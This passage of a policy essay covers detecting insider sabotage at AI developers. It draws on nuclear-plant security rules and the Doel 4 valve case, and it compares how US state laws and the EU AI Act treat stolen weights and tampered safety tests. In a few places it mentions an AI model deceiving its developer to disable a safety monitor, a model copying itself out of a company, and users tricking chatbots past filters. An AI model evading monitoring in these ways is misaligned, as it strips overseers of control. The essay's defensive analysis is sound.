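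Companies have reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the 2023 break-in. A disclosure may frighten customers and investors, invite lawsuits, and show other employees that sabotage is possible. Companies may also fail to find sabotage. AI Frontiers argues that security is expensive and slows research, so competition leads companies to spend too little on it, and a company that doesn't check its safety tests for tampering won't find any to disclose.

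The absence of public cases proves little. Suppose that each of ten frontier developers has a 5% chance every year of an insider tampering with a safety-critical system. Even if every case becomes public, the chance of seeing none in three years is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If only half become public, that chance rises to about 47%. The 5% figure is invented, but a risk that high would be serious, and the public record can't rule it out.

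The lack of reports is still some evidence that crude attacks, such as disabling a well-known product or destroying a major training run, are uncommon. These would be difficult to keep secret for years because AI researchers change jobs often and talk to one another. The ByteDance rumours, for example, spread within months. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that small changes to safety tests are uncommon, since people outside the company, and perhaps even inside it, might have no way to notice them.

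## How can insider sabotage be detected?

Some industries have been legally required for decades to look for saboteurs among their own staff, so an AI law could draw on existing rules. American nuclear power plants have the most detailed ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) wrote into lasting regulations many of the measures the agency had ordered in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001.

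### What American nuclear plants must do

A plant first has to decide whom it can trust to work unsupervised. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers everyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also covers anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site, along with the guards and the officials who grant access. The vetting has four steps:

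1. The applicant signs a consent form. They have the right to see what the plant collects about them and to correct errors.
2. The plant verifies the applicant's identity, job history, credit history and criminal record, and asks people outside the family about their character. If a former employer doesn't answer within three working days, the plant has to confirm the job through another source.
3. The applicant takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores raise concerns, and everyone applying for one of the most critical jobs.
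4. A reviewing official at the plant decides whether the applicant is trustworthy and reliable.

Vetting can't predict how someone will behave ten years later, so the plant has to keep monitoring people after vetting them. Under its behavioural observation programme, everybody with unescorted access must watch for worrying behaviour in colleagues and report it. They pass an exam on what to look for and take refresher training about once a year. If the reviewing official has reason to doubt the person named in a report, the official withdraws that person's access during the investigation. Staff must also report their own arrests and criminal charges promptly.

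The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* also requires each plant to run an insider mitigation programme that combines vetting and observation with drug and alcohol testing, cybersecurity and physical barriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for plants, *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), says one measure isn't enough because insiders can use their access, authority and knowledge of the site to get around it. An insider might photograph the security systems, learn the shift patterns and tamper with safety equipment well before an attack.

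The guide lists five minimum elements, taken from a 2003 order: a decision on access, initial and random drug and alcohol tests, medical and psychological assessments, a supervisor's review at least once a year, and periodic reinvestigation. For staff in the most critical jobs, plants repeat the criminal and credit checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five.

At a nuclear plant, vital equipment must be behind at least two physical barriers, and only people on an access list may reach it. If the operator learns of a credible threat, everyone in a vital area must stay within sight of another person. The operator also identifies "target sets", which are combinations of equipment that a saboteur would have to disable to damage the reactor core. It must consider cyberattacks when it draws them up.

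The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now wants to relax some of these rules. Its June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would end the repeat credit checks because operating experience suggests they add little. It would also end the annual review for employees whose supervisors already see them often, and make audits less frequent. Some plants designed so that a saboteur has no achievable target could skip psychological tests. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency's routine security inspections would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. A presidential order had told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens, so these changes reflect a policy goal as well as experience.

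### Classified contracts and dangerous pathogens

American companies with classified government contracts follow part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations. Each company must run an insider-threat programme under a named senior official, gather relevant information from across the business, and report to the government any signs of an insider threat. Employees take insider-threat training before they see classified material and every year afterwards, and the company monitors activity on its classified computer systems.

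The main difference from a nuclear plant is that the government investigates each person and grants the clearance. It can search records that a company can't. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the government could give AI developers more access to its vetting programmes even if it imposed no binding security standards on them.

US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens follow part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, among other rules. The FBI screens each person before they get access, and an approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from staff about themselves and their colleagues. Laboratories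 also record who enters the areas where the pathogens are held and when.

The government added these extra checks in 2012. Four years earlier, the FBI had concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a respected scientist whose job involved handling anthrax, and a rule that kept unqualified people out would not have stopped him.

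### The open valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, the Doel 4 reactor near Antwerp, Belgium, shut down automatically. According to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*, somebody had manually opened a valve meant to drain the turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank if there was a fire. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, and the loss of oil severely damaged the turbine.

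The turbine was in a non-nuclear part of the plant. An official statement in Industrial Info Resources' *Sabotage Shuts Belgian Nuclear Plant* rated the incident at level 1 on the seven-level international scale and said it had no effect on the safety of staff or the public. The repair still cost €30 million, and the reactor stayed shut for four and a half months, according to AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that Electrabel, the operator, could lose €40 million of income a month. At that rate, the lost income would have been about €180 million.

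Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve. They couldn't tell which one, because there were no cameras near the valve and the badge system was poor. A witness described an unknown man in dark clothing and glasses or safety goggles. The investigators also found suspicious acts such as glue in locks. In 2014 a Belgian official said the investigators were focusing on terrorism, but nobody has established a motive. The magistrate closed the investigation after seven years without charging anyone, although prosecutors still had to decide whether the evidence against "certain persons" justified taking them to court.

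After the sabotage, the plant introduced a "four eyes" rule, which requires at least two people in strategic areas. According to Electrabel's *Doel 4*, the company also added many cameras, locked major installations, barred staff from some areas and tightened access controls. The cameras help trace sabotage, and the second person makes it harder to carry out.

An AI company could have the same problem as the Belgian investigators. If ten engineers shared one login for the server that scores safety tests, the company might discover that someone had changed the scores but never find out who.

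### How organisations miss the warning signs

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons from insider failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere. Sagan later explained that nuclear security already had many best-practice guides, but they rarely described the mistakes that had made the advice necessary (*Insider Threats Panel*, 2017).

The study warns managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, that background checks will solve the problem, or that colleagues will act on warning signs. The related book includes a chapter on Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had noticed his extremist statements, but the Army still promoted him earlier that year. Requiring staff to report odd behaviour therefore achieves little unless somebody collects the reports and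 has the authority to respond.

Bunn and Sagan also stress that disgruntled employees are dangerous. Insiders have sabotaged reactors, and one detonated explosives on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel. Bunn and Sagan think many of these people wanted to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. Tian's quarrel over computing power at ByteDance was similarly mundane. Dealing fairly with complaints may therefore prevent some sabotage, and it costs far less than surveillance.

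According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This is strong evidence that guards and fences are not enough, but weaker evidence about how often insiders commit crimes, because insiders will commit most of the crimes at a site that keeps outsiders out, even if such crimes are rare. The finding also concerns theft, not sabotage.

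Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents. AI companies similarly know little about their rivals' insider cases beyond what becomes public.

### What would carry over to an AI developer?

Staff at a nuclear plant seldom alter the equipment in its few vital areas, but engineers at an AI company change code constantly, and most of the changes are unrelated to safety. Strictly controlling every change would halt the company's work.

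A developer could identify its target sets, meaning the combinations of tests, filters, monitors and access controls that a saboteur would have to defeat before a dangerous model reached users. It could then apply strict controls only to those sets. Six controls seem particularly useful.

| Control | What it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval of changes | One person secretly altering a test, filter or system prompt | Two people working together, or a careless reviewer |
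| Tamper-evident logs | An insider hiding what they did | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Traceable training data and weights | Someone swapping or altering a file | Bad data that came in through the approved process |
| Independent repetition of safety tests | Rigged results | Hidden behaviour that neither test looks for |
| Rotation of duties | Schemes that need one person's constant attention | A single quick act |
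| Reporting channels | Misconduct by managers, and signs that software can't interpret | Sabotage that no colleague notices |

The software that manages the company's code should block each change until someone other than its author has approved it. The company should choose the reviewer, since a saboteur would choose a friend. Reviewers have to understand the code, so the pool might be a team of ten. If two saboteurs were on that team and the company picked reviewers at random, the chance of one reviewing the other's change would be one in nine, compared with about 1 in 5,000 if reviewers were drawn from a whole company of 5,000.

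The administrators who can switch off the approval rule need a similar restraint. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing tasks so that no single person or team can carry out operations that broadly affect a system.

A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An administrator with full control could recalculate them all to hide an edit, so the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone that administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. A log like this would not have stopped anyone from opening the valve at Doel, but it might have identified the culprit.

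**Traceability.** The company can take a fingerprint of every training dataset, every version of the training code and every saved copy of the weights. It can then confirm that the model it releases is the one its safety team tested. If it later discovers a corrupted batch of data, it can also identify which models were trained on that batch. The fingerprints would not reveal 250 poisoned documents that were already in a dataset when the company approved it.

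**Repeated tests.** A separate team should rerun the safety tests with its own copy of the code, on a model with the same fingerprint. The two results won't match exactly because a model's answers vary. If a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and each team tries 500, two honest results would usually differ by less than four percentage points. If the first team reported 1% and the second found 10%, someone would have made a serious mistake or cheated.

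AI companies could also check their safety tests and monitors with planted cases, as nuclear plants do under their drug-testing rules. Plants send their laboratories blind samples whose contents the plants already know, and a wrong result indicates a problem with the laboratory's testing. An AI company could similarly submit a model it knows to be dangerous, without warning the team that runs the test. It could also send a fake dangerous request past a misuse monitor, which is one of the few ways to tell whether someone has disabled the monitor or it has had nothing to report.

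Rotating staff between roles, like the compulsory holidays at RAND's level 4, gives a colleague the chance to notice something odd. But it also increases the number of people who learn how to change a critical system. A company could reduce this risk by rotating reviewers more often than people with direct access.

**Reporting.** Staff need a way to raise concerns with someone outside their own management, because the head of safety testing could be falsifying the results. If the company's leaders secretly abolish a safeguard, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, staff have to report it to someone outside the company.

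### Why most alarms would be false

These controls mostly concern changes to systems. Companies can also monitor people's behaviour, using the kind of software RAND includes at level 3. A paper by INSA, an American association of intelligence and security organisations, describes a shift from fixed rules and manual log checks towards AI. It cites an industry survey in which 83% of organisations reported at least one insider attack in the past year. That figure doesn't measure the share of employees who are attackers, which determines how far a company should trust an alarm.

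Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are saboteurs, and its software detects 80% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. On average, the software will flag 1.6 saboteurs and about 50 innocent people. Although the software seems quite accurate, only about 3% of the people it flags will be saboteurs.

Suppose the company adds a second check with the same accuracy. For example, a reviewer might examine the flagged person's recent changes to critical systems without knowing why the software raised the alarm. The result depends on how the company combines the checks and whether both are wrong in the same cases.

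| Rule | Innocent people flagged | Saboteurs flagged, on average | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Both of two independent checks | 0.5 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Both checks, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 25 | 1.3 | 5% |
| Either of two independent checks | 99 | 1.9 | 2% |

Requiring two independent alarms protects nearly all innocent staff, but the company misses 36% of saboteurs instead of the 20% it would miss with one. The protection depends on the alarms being independent. If both checks flag people who work at night, for example, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms, so a company should use checks that look at different kinds of evidence.

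False alarms also accumulate. If the software reassesses everyone each month and its errors are independent between months, it will flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In reality, it would probably flag some of the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would come under suspicion but each would be treated worse.

A single alarm therefore justifies a closer look at the work, but it is a very poor reason to punish anyone. The fact that few alarms are correct also helps explain why human reviewers miss real threats. An investigator who has cleared 30 people in a row may not look very hard at the next one.

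### Privacy

Nuclear-style vetting is intrusive. A plant examines applicants' debts and mental health, and later randomly tests staff for drugs. Applicants consent to the background checks, but they have little choice, because a plant can deny access to anyone who refuses, and other plants can see that an applicant withdrew consent.

Before letting someone in, a plant must check industry lists to confirm that no other plant currently bars them. A shared list might suit AI companies too, since it would stop a saboteur from joining a rival unnoticed. But there are so few frontier developers that one mistaken entry could end a researcher's career.

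A developer doesn't need most of this information. A rule that two people must approve every change to a safety test applies to everyone equally and doesn't require checking anyone's credit report. The company could limit personal vetting to the few people who can override its controls. It could also copy the nuclear rules that let employees see and correct their files, and have someone independent hear appeals. The company would still monitor work systems, which some employees will dislike, but this is easier to justify than monitoring their private lives.

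### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

A security programme can easily turn into surveillance of immigrants, on whom American AI companies depend heavily. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

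Foreign birth is also a very poor way to find saboteurs. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 staff in the example above were born abroad, including both saboteurs. Only one in a thousand of them would be guilty, so suspecting all of them would be right far less often than the software. It would also miss people like Tian and Wang, who both worked for companies in China.

One argument for extra scrutiny of foreign employees is that some governments pressure their citizens abroad, for instance by threatening relatives at home. This danger is real, but an employee under such pressure is a victim as well as a risk, and is more likely to tell a company that offers confidential help than one that treats the employee as a suspect. The nuclear access rule requires a plant to check a foreign applicant's immigration status, but the reasons it lists for refusal concern conduct, such as falsifying one's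 history.

### Would monitoring frighten off whistleblowers?

A sensible rule for catching saboteurs could also flag whistleblowers. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, for example, plant staff should report unusual interest in security practices and involvement in activities outside someone's normal work. An engineer who suspects that her company is faking safety tests might behave in the same ways, opening another team's files, asking how the monitoring works and saving copies of what she finds.

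Staff may stay silent if they expect managers to misuse the monitoring, even if no manager ever does. They have some reason to be wary. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had put former employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. A duty to monitor insiders could make a developer less safe if it discouraged staff from reporting what they saw, because all three regimes above depend partly on such reports.

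Companies can reduce this problem by separating security from safety reporting. The security team should have no access to the reporting channel, and an employee's direct manager should not decide what happens after an alarm about them. An outside reviewer could examine any alarm about someone who has already made a safety report. Nuclear plants have a related difficulty with confidential counselling. The guide says counsellors should alert security staff to anyone who might harm others, without giving the impression that asking for help leads to punishment. Doing both is hard, and the guide doesn't explain how. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help, but it usually takes effect only after an employer has retaliated.

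### Do these programmes work?

There is little direct evidence on how to detect insider sabotage. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of research, including studies at an American defence centre for personnel security. It finds that organisations have become better at understanding and reducing some types of insider threat, but that significant gaps remain. It argues for paying more attention to human behaviour instead of relying purely on technology.

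Sabotage is too rare for simple comparisons to show whether insider-threat programmes work. If ten companies together suffered one serious case every five years, and these programmes halved the rate, the companies would average one case over ten years instead of two. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. American nuclear plants have such programmes and have not had a disaster, which is encouraging, but automatic shutdown systems and the rarity of people who want to cause one may have contributed as much.

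Evidence about individual measures is somewhat better. Past cases show that background checks miss some insider threats, and the US nuclear regulator has found little value in repeating credit checks. The case for cameras and two-person rules rests mostly on reasoning from failures such as Doel, where both were missing. That reasoning is fairly convincing because it depends on how the measures work and doesn't require predicting which employees will become threats.

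A company could also measure its own defences. Nuclear plants test their guards by having a mock adversary team attack the site. An AI developer's board could authorise a trusted engineer to try to slip harmless changes into a safety test without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 12 of 15 attempts, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The engineer might also be less inventive than a real saboteur, who would have months to prepare. The result would still be a better estimate of the detection rate than an invented figure.

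## What do state and European laws require?

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union clearly requires a developer to protect its algorithmic secrets. All address model security, and the three state laws expressly cover insiders who might copy or alter a model's weights. None separately requires a developer to look for sabotage of safety tests, monitors or access controls, although a developer can bind itself to do so in the safety plan it must publish.

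The California, New York and Illinois laws share a "core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

The European rules differ in legal force. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds companies directly. Recital 115 is in the Act's preamble, which creates no duties of its own, though courts may use it to interpret the articles. The Code of Practice is a detailed set of commitments that companies can choose to sign.

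| Rule | Whom it covers | Secrets or only weights? | Insiders | Sabotage of internal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Unreleased weights | Yes, if they might copy or alter weights | Altered weights; other systems only if the company's own plan covers them |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Unreleased weights | As in California | As in California |
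| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027, with the safety plan and audits from 2028 | As in California | Unreleased weights | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit that assesses internal controls |
| Article 55, EU AI Act (binding) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice those above 10^25 operations | The model and its physical infrastructure | No express mention | No express mention |
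| Recital 115, EU AI Act (not binding) | The same providers | Lists algorithms among the things a company could secure | No express mention, though "unauthorised access" could include theirs | Mentions circumvention of safety measures |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign | The model | Yes, including AI models | Counts sabotage by a model as an insider threat |

### Who has to follow California's law?

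SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines affiliates by common control, so a corporate group can't avoid the revenue test by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

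California uses revenue to decide which companies are large frontier developers, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would use research spending. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money on research and sold nothing would be well above their threshold but would not be a large frontier developer in California. If it had trained a big enough model, it would still have to report certain incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released. It would not need a safety plan, even though it might hold very valuable secrets.

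By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

### The clause on weights

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including testing for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and responding to incidents. One topic is how the company's cybersecurity protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

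This clause covers more than theft by hackers. "Internal parties" must include employees and probably includes contractors. The word "modification" means the clause covers integrity as well as confidentiality, so a company has to explain how it would stop an engineer from secretly editing a model before release.

But the clause protects only weights, which the statute defines as numerical parameters that training adjusts. It doesn't cover unpublished training methods, the code that scores a safety test, the filter that blocks dangerous requests or the log that records who opened a file. A saboteur could alter all of these without changing the weights.

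The clause is unclear about two cases that would matter in practice. If an insider slipped poisoned documents into the training data, the weights would change through a training run that the company had authorized, which may or may not count as an "unauthorized modification". Many companies also let customers use a model over the internet while keeping its weights secret. The clause covers such a model if "unreleased" describes the weights, but not if it describes the model.

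The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits stolen secrets badly. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a foreign state used a stolen technique to train its own model, and that model helped somebody release a pathogen, a prosecutor would have to argue that the original developer's work on a different model had materially contributed to the deaths. A court might accept this, but a company writing its plan has little reason to read its duties so broadly.

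SB 53 does mention trade secrets, but only as something that companies and officials may keep out of the documents they publish or share.

### Promises that the company writes itself

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects its model weights, but sets no minimum level of security. The protections could fall anywhere from RAND's level 1 to level 5. A company that truthfully wrote that its defences are not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service would still comply with this part of the law.

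Once the company has published its plan, however, the commitments in it are legally binding, and each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models. For example, a company that had promised to have two people approve every change to its safety tests would break the law if it let one person approve a change alone.

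This gives companies a reason to promise little. A vague plan is harder to violate than a specific one, so even a company with excellent security could reduce its legal risk by describing only part of it. Publication gives companies a reason to say more, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the plans and question any that lack detail. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between companies that sell to cautious banks and those that sell to the public.

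The plan does offer some protection against the last of Ball and Ramakrishnan's three cases, in which a developer secretly abolishes an internal safeguard. A company that makes a material change to its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its leaders can still drop a safeguard that was in the plan, but if the change is material, they can't lawfully keep it secret for longer than that. The company makes the initial judgement about whether a change is material. State law still does more about this case than about a stolen secret, even though theft receives much more attention.

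Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and only large frontier developers face them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test. A failure that lasted for months might count as several violations, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. A large company may care less about the penalty than about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

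### Incidents that nobody has to report

All frontier developers in California, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
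- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test, to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If an unreleased model's weights are stolen, SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft until somebody is hurt. By then the report would be of little use to other developers, who might have been able to check their own systems for the same intruder if they had known sooner.

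The treatment of sabotage is odder, because the duty to report it depends on whether the saboteur is an AI or a person. If an AI agent deceived its developer to disable a safety monitor, and this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report it even if nobody was harmed. The company would not have to report an engineer who disabled the same monitor for the same purpose, again without harming anyone, although the danger to the public could be identical. The difference probably reflects the drafters' concern with models that escape control, and a legislature could remove it by adding a few words to cover sabotage by people.

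The known cases show how narrow the duty is. Based on public accounts, neither the 2023 break-in at OpenAI nor the recorder in its conference room would have been a critical safety incident, since neither is known to have involved weights or an injury. The unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt also seem to fall outside the definition, because they did not alter the weights and no one has linked them to an injury. If xAI's published plan had promised to review such changes, the company might have been liable for breaking that promise.

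SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. If a saboteur rigs a safety test and the company unknowingly publishes the false result, the company has probably done nothing unlawful. This is fair to the company, but it means the ban gives companies little extra reason to check whether their tests still work.

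### Protection for people who speak up

California's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

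A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. This helps when an executive falsifies safety results, although in a small safety team the accused might easily guess who complained.

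Court procedure also favours the employee. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order to protect her before the case ends, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether other staff would otherwise be afraid to come forward.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only a small group of employees, which probably excludes an engineer who works on advertising and notices a disabled monitor. Kodama and Chen point out that an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of a statute, including SB 53. Neither protection does much for someone who reports unguarded secrets. A researcher who reported that her company left its best training methods on an open server would have no breach of SB 53 to report,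 unless the company had promised to protect them, and she would have to link the methods to a catastrophe. SB 53 also doesn't restrict the monitoring of staff, so security software could still flag an employee who was gathering evidence.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on weights word for word, along with the two thresholds and the definition of a critical safety incident, so it leaves the same gaps for secrets and safety-critical systems.

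The main differences concern detail and enforcement. A company's plan must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires it to describe only its approach. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which might reveal a foreign investor with an interest in its research. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, which makes it easier to notice a company that wrongly treats itself as exempt,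 though the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The office can write rules to implement the law, and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly require companies to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. It probably could not order companies to protect algorithmic secrets, because nothing in the Act imposes that duty.

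New York's law has no whistleblower section. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That includes any popular chatbot, but perhaps not an unreleased model that a company uses only in its California offices.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law does not require companies to publish a plan until 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies New York's penalties and the clause on weights, and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

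Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety plans. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have real authority. Of all the state laws' requirements, this comes closest to an examination of safety-critical systems. An auditor checking the controls might discover that someone has switched off a monitor, even if the company's plan never mentions sabotage.

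The Illinois whistleblower section closely follows California's, but omits its rules on temporary court orders and the burden of proof. The Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 is about something else. Until the legislature corrects this, employees may be unsure whether their reports to the state could be made public.

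### Europe's binding duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires a company to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for any general-purpose model with systemic risk, and for the model's physical infrastructure. It began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. A systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the European market, public safety or fundamental rights, among other things. According to Kodama and Chen, the rules apply to a company if it used at least 10^25 operations to train a model and deployed that model in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and there is no revenue test.

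Unlike the state laws, Article 55 requires a company's security to be "adequate". A company with poor security could comply with California's clause on weights by describing that security honestly, but it could not comply with Article 55. But the article doesn't say which attackers a company has to withstand, so a regulator and a company could disagree in almost any case about whether security is adequate.

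The possible penalties are also much larger. Article 101 of the Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

The article protects the model and its infrastructure. A secret training method is neither, at least in ordinary language. The duty presumably covers theft by an insider, since adequate protection for a model has to account for the people who work on it. By the same argument, it could cover the access controls that guard the weights. The duty is harder to extend to a test of whether the model is dangerous, because rigging the test doesn't make the model less secure.

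Recital 115 of the EU AI Act is the only part of these laws that might support a duty to protect secrets. It says that protection "could be facilitated by securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". It suggests measures such as operational security and physical access controls, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances".

The recital lists algorithms separately from weights, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the drafters saw algorithms as part of what an AI company should guard. But the recital says only that securing algorithms could help, not that companies must do it. It presents this as a way to protect the model from threats such as theft and cyberattack, so it may not cover a technique that would mainly help a thief build a different model. "Algorithms" might also mean the software that runs the finished model, not the researchers' knowledge of how to train one.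 Finally, a court couldn't rely on the recital without an article to interpret, and Article 55 doesn't mention algorithms.

The recital comes a little closer to addressing sabotage. It says that companies should consider "circumvention of safety measures" and unauthorized releases when they protect against malicious use or attacks. An employee who disabled a misuse filter would be circumventing a safety measure, but the phrase might equally refer to users who trick a chatbot into answering forbidden questions, which is a more common problem.

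### The code that companies sign

The Code of Practice is more specific about what "adequate" means. Companies that sign it commit to setting a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they will defend their models against. According to Kodama and Chen, the goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix counts a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat. The company must adopt security measures that meet the goal, and may tighten a model's protection as development advances.

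This minimum is close to the first three of RAND's five classes of attacker and doesn't include foreign intelligence services. A company has to add them if it expects them to attack, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that no state is interested in its models, but the code leaves that judgement to the company in the first instance. The security goal once again covers the model and not the methods used to train it, so a signatory could meet the goal in full and still let employees discuss its best training methods in public.

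The code is much stricter than the states about reporting incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not it has injured anyone. They have two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include a root cause analysis, which could reveal an insider's role, since a company would struggle to explain how its weights were stolen without explaining who had access to them.

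The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety part, and Meta declined to. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with Article 55, at least until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. A company that doesn't sign must show this by other adequate means. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so its security is likely to be measured against the code anyway. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

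Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and signatories should have followed the code since then. The Commission could not enforce the rules, or fine a company for breaching Article 55, until August 2026.

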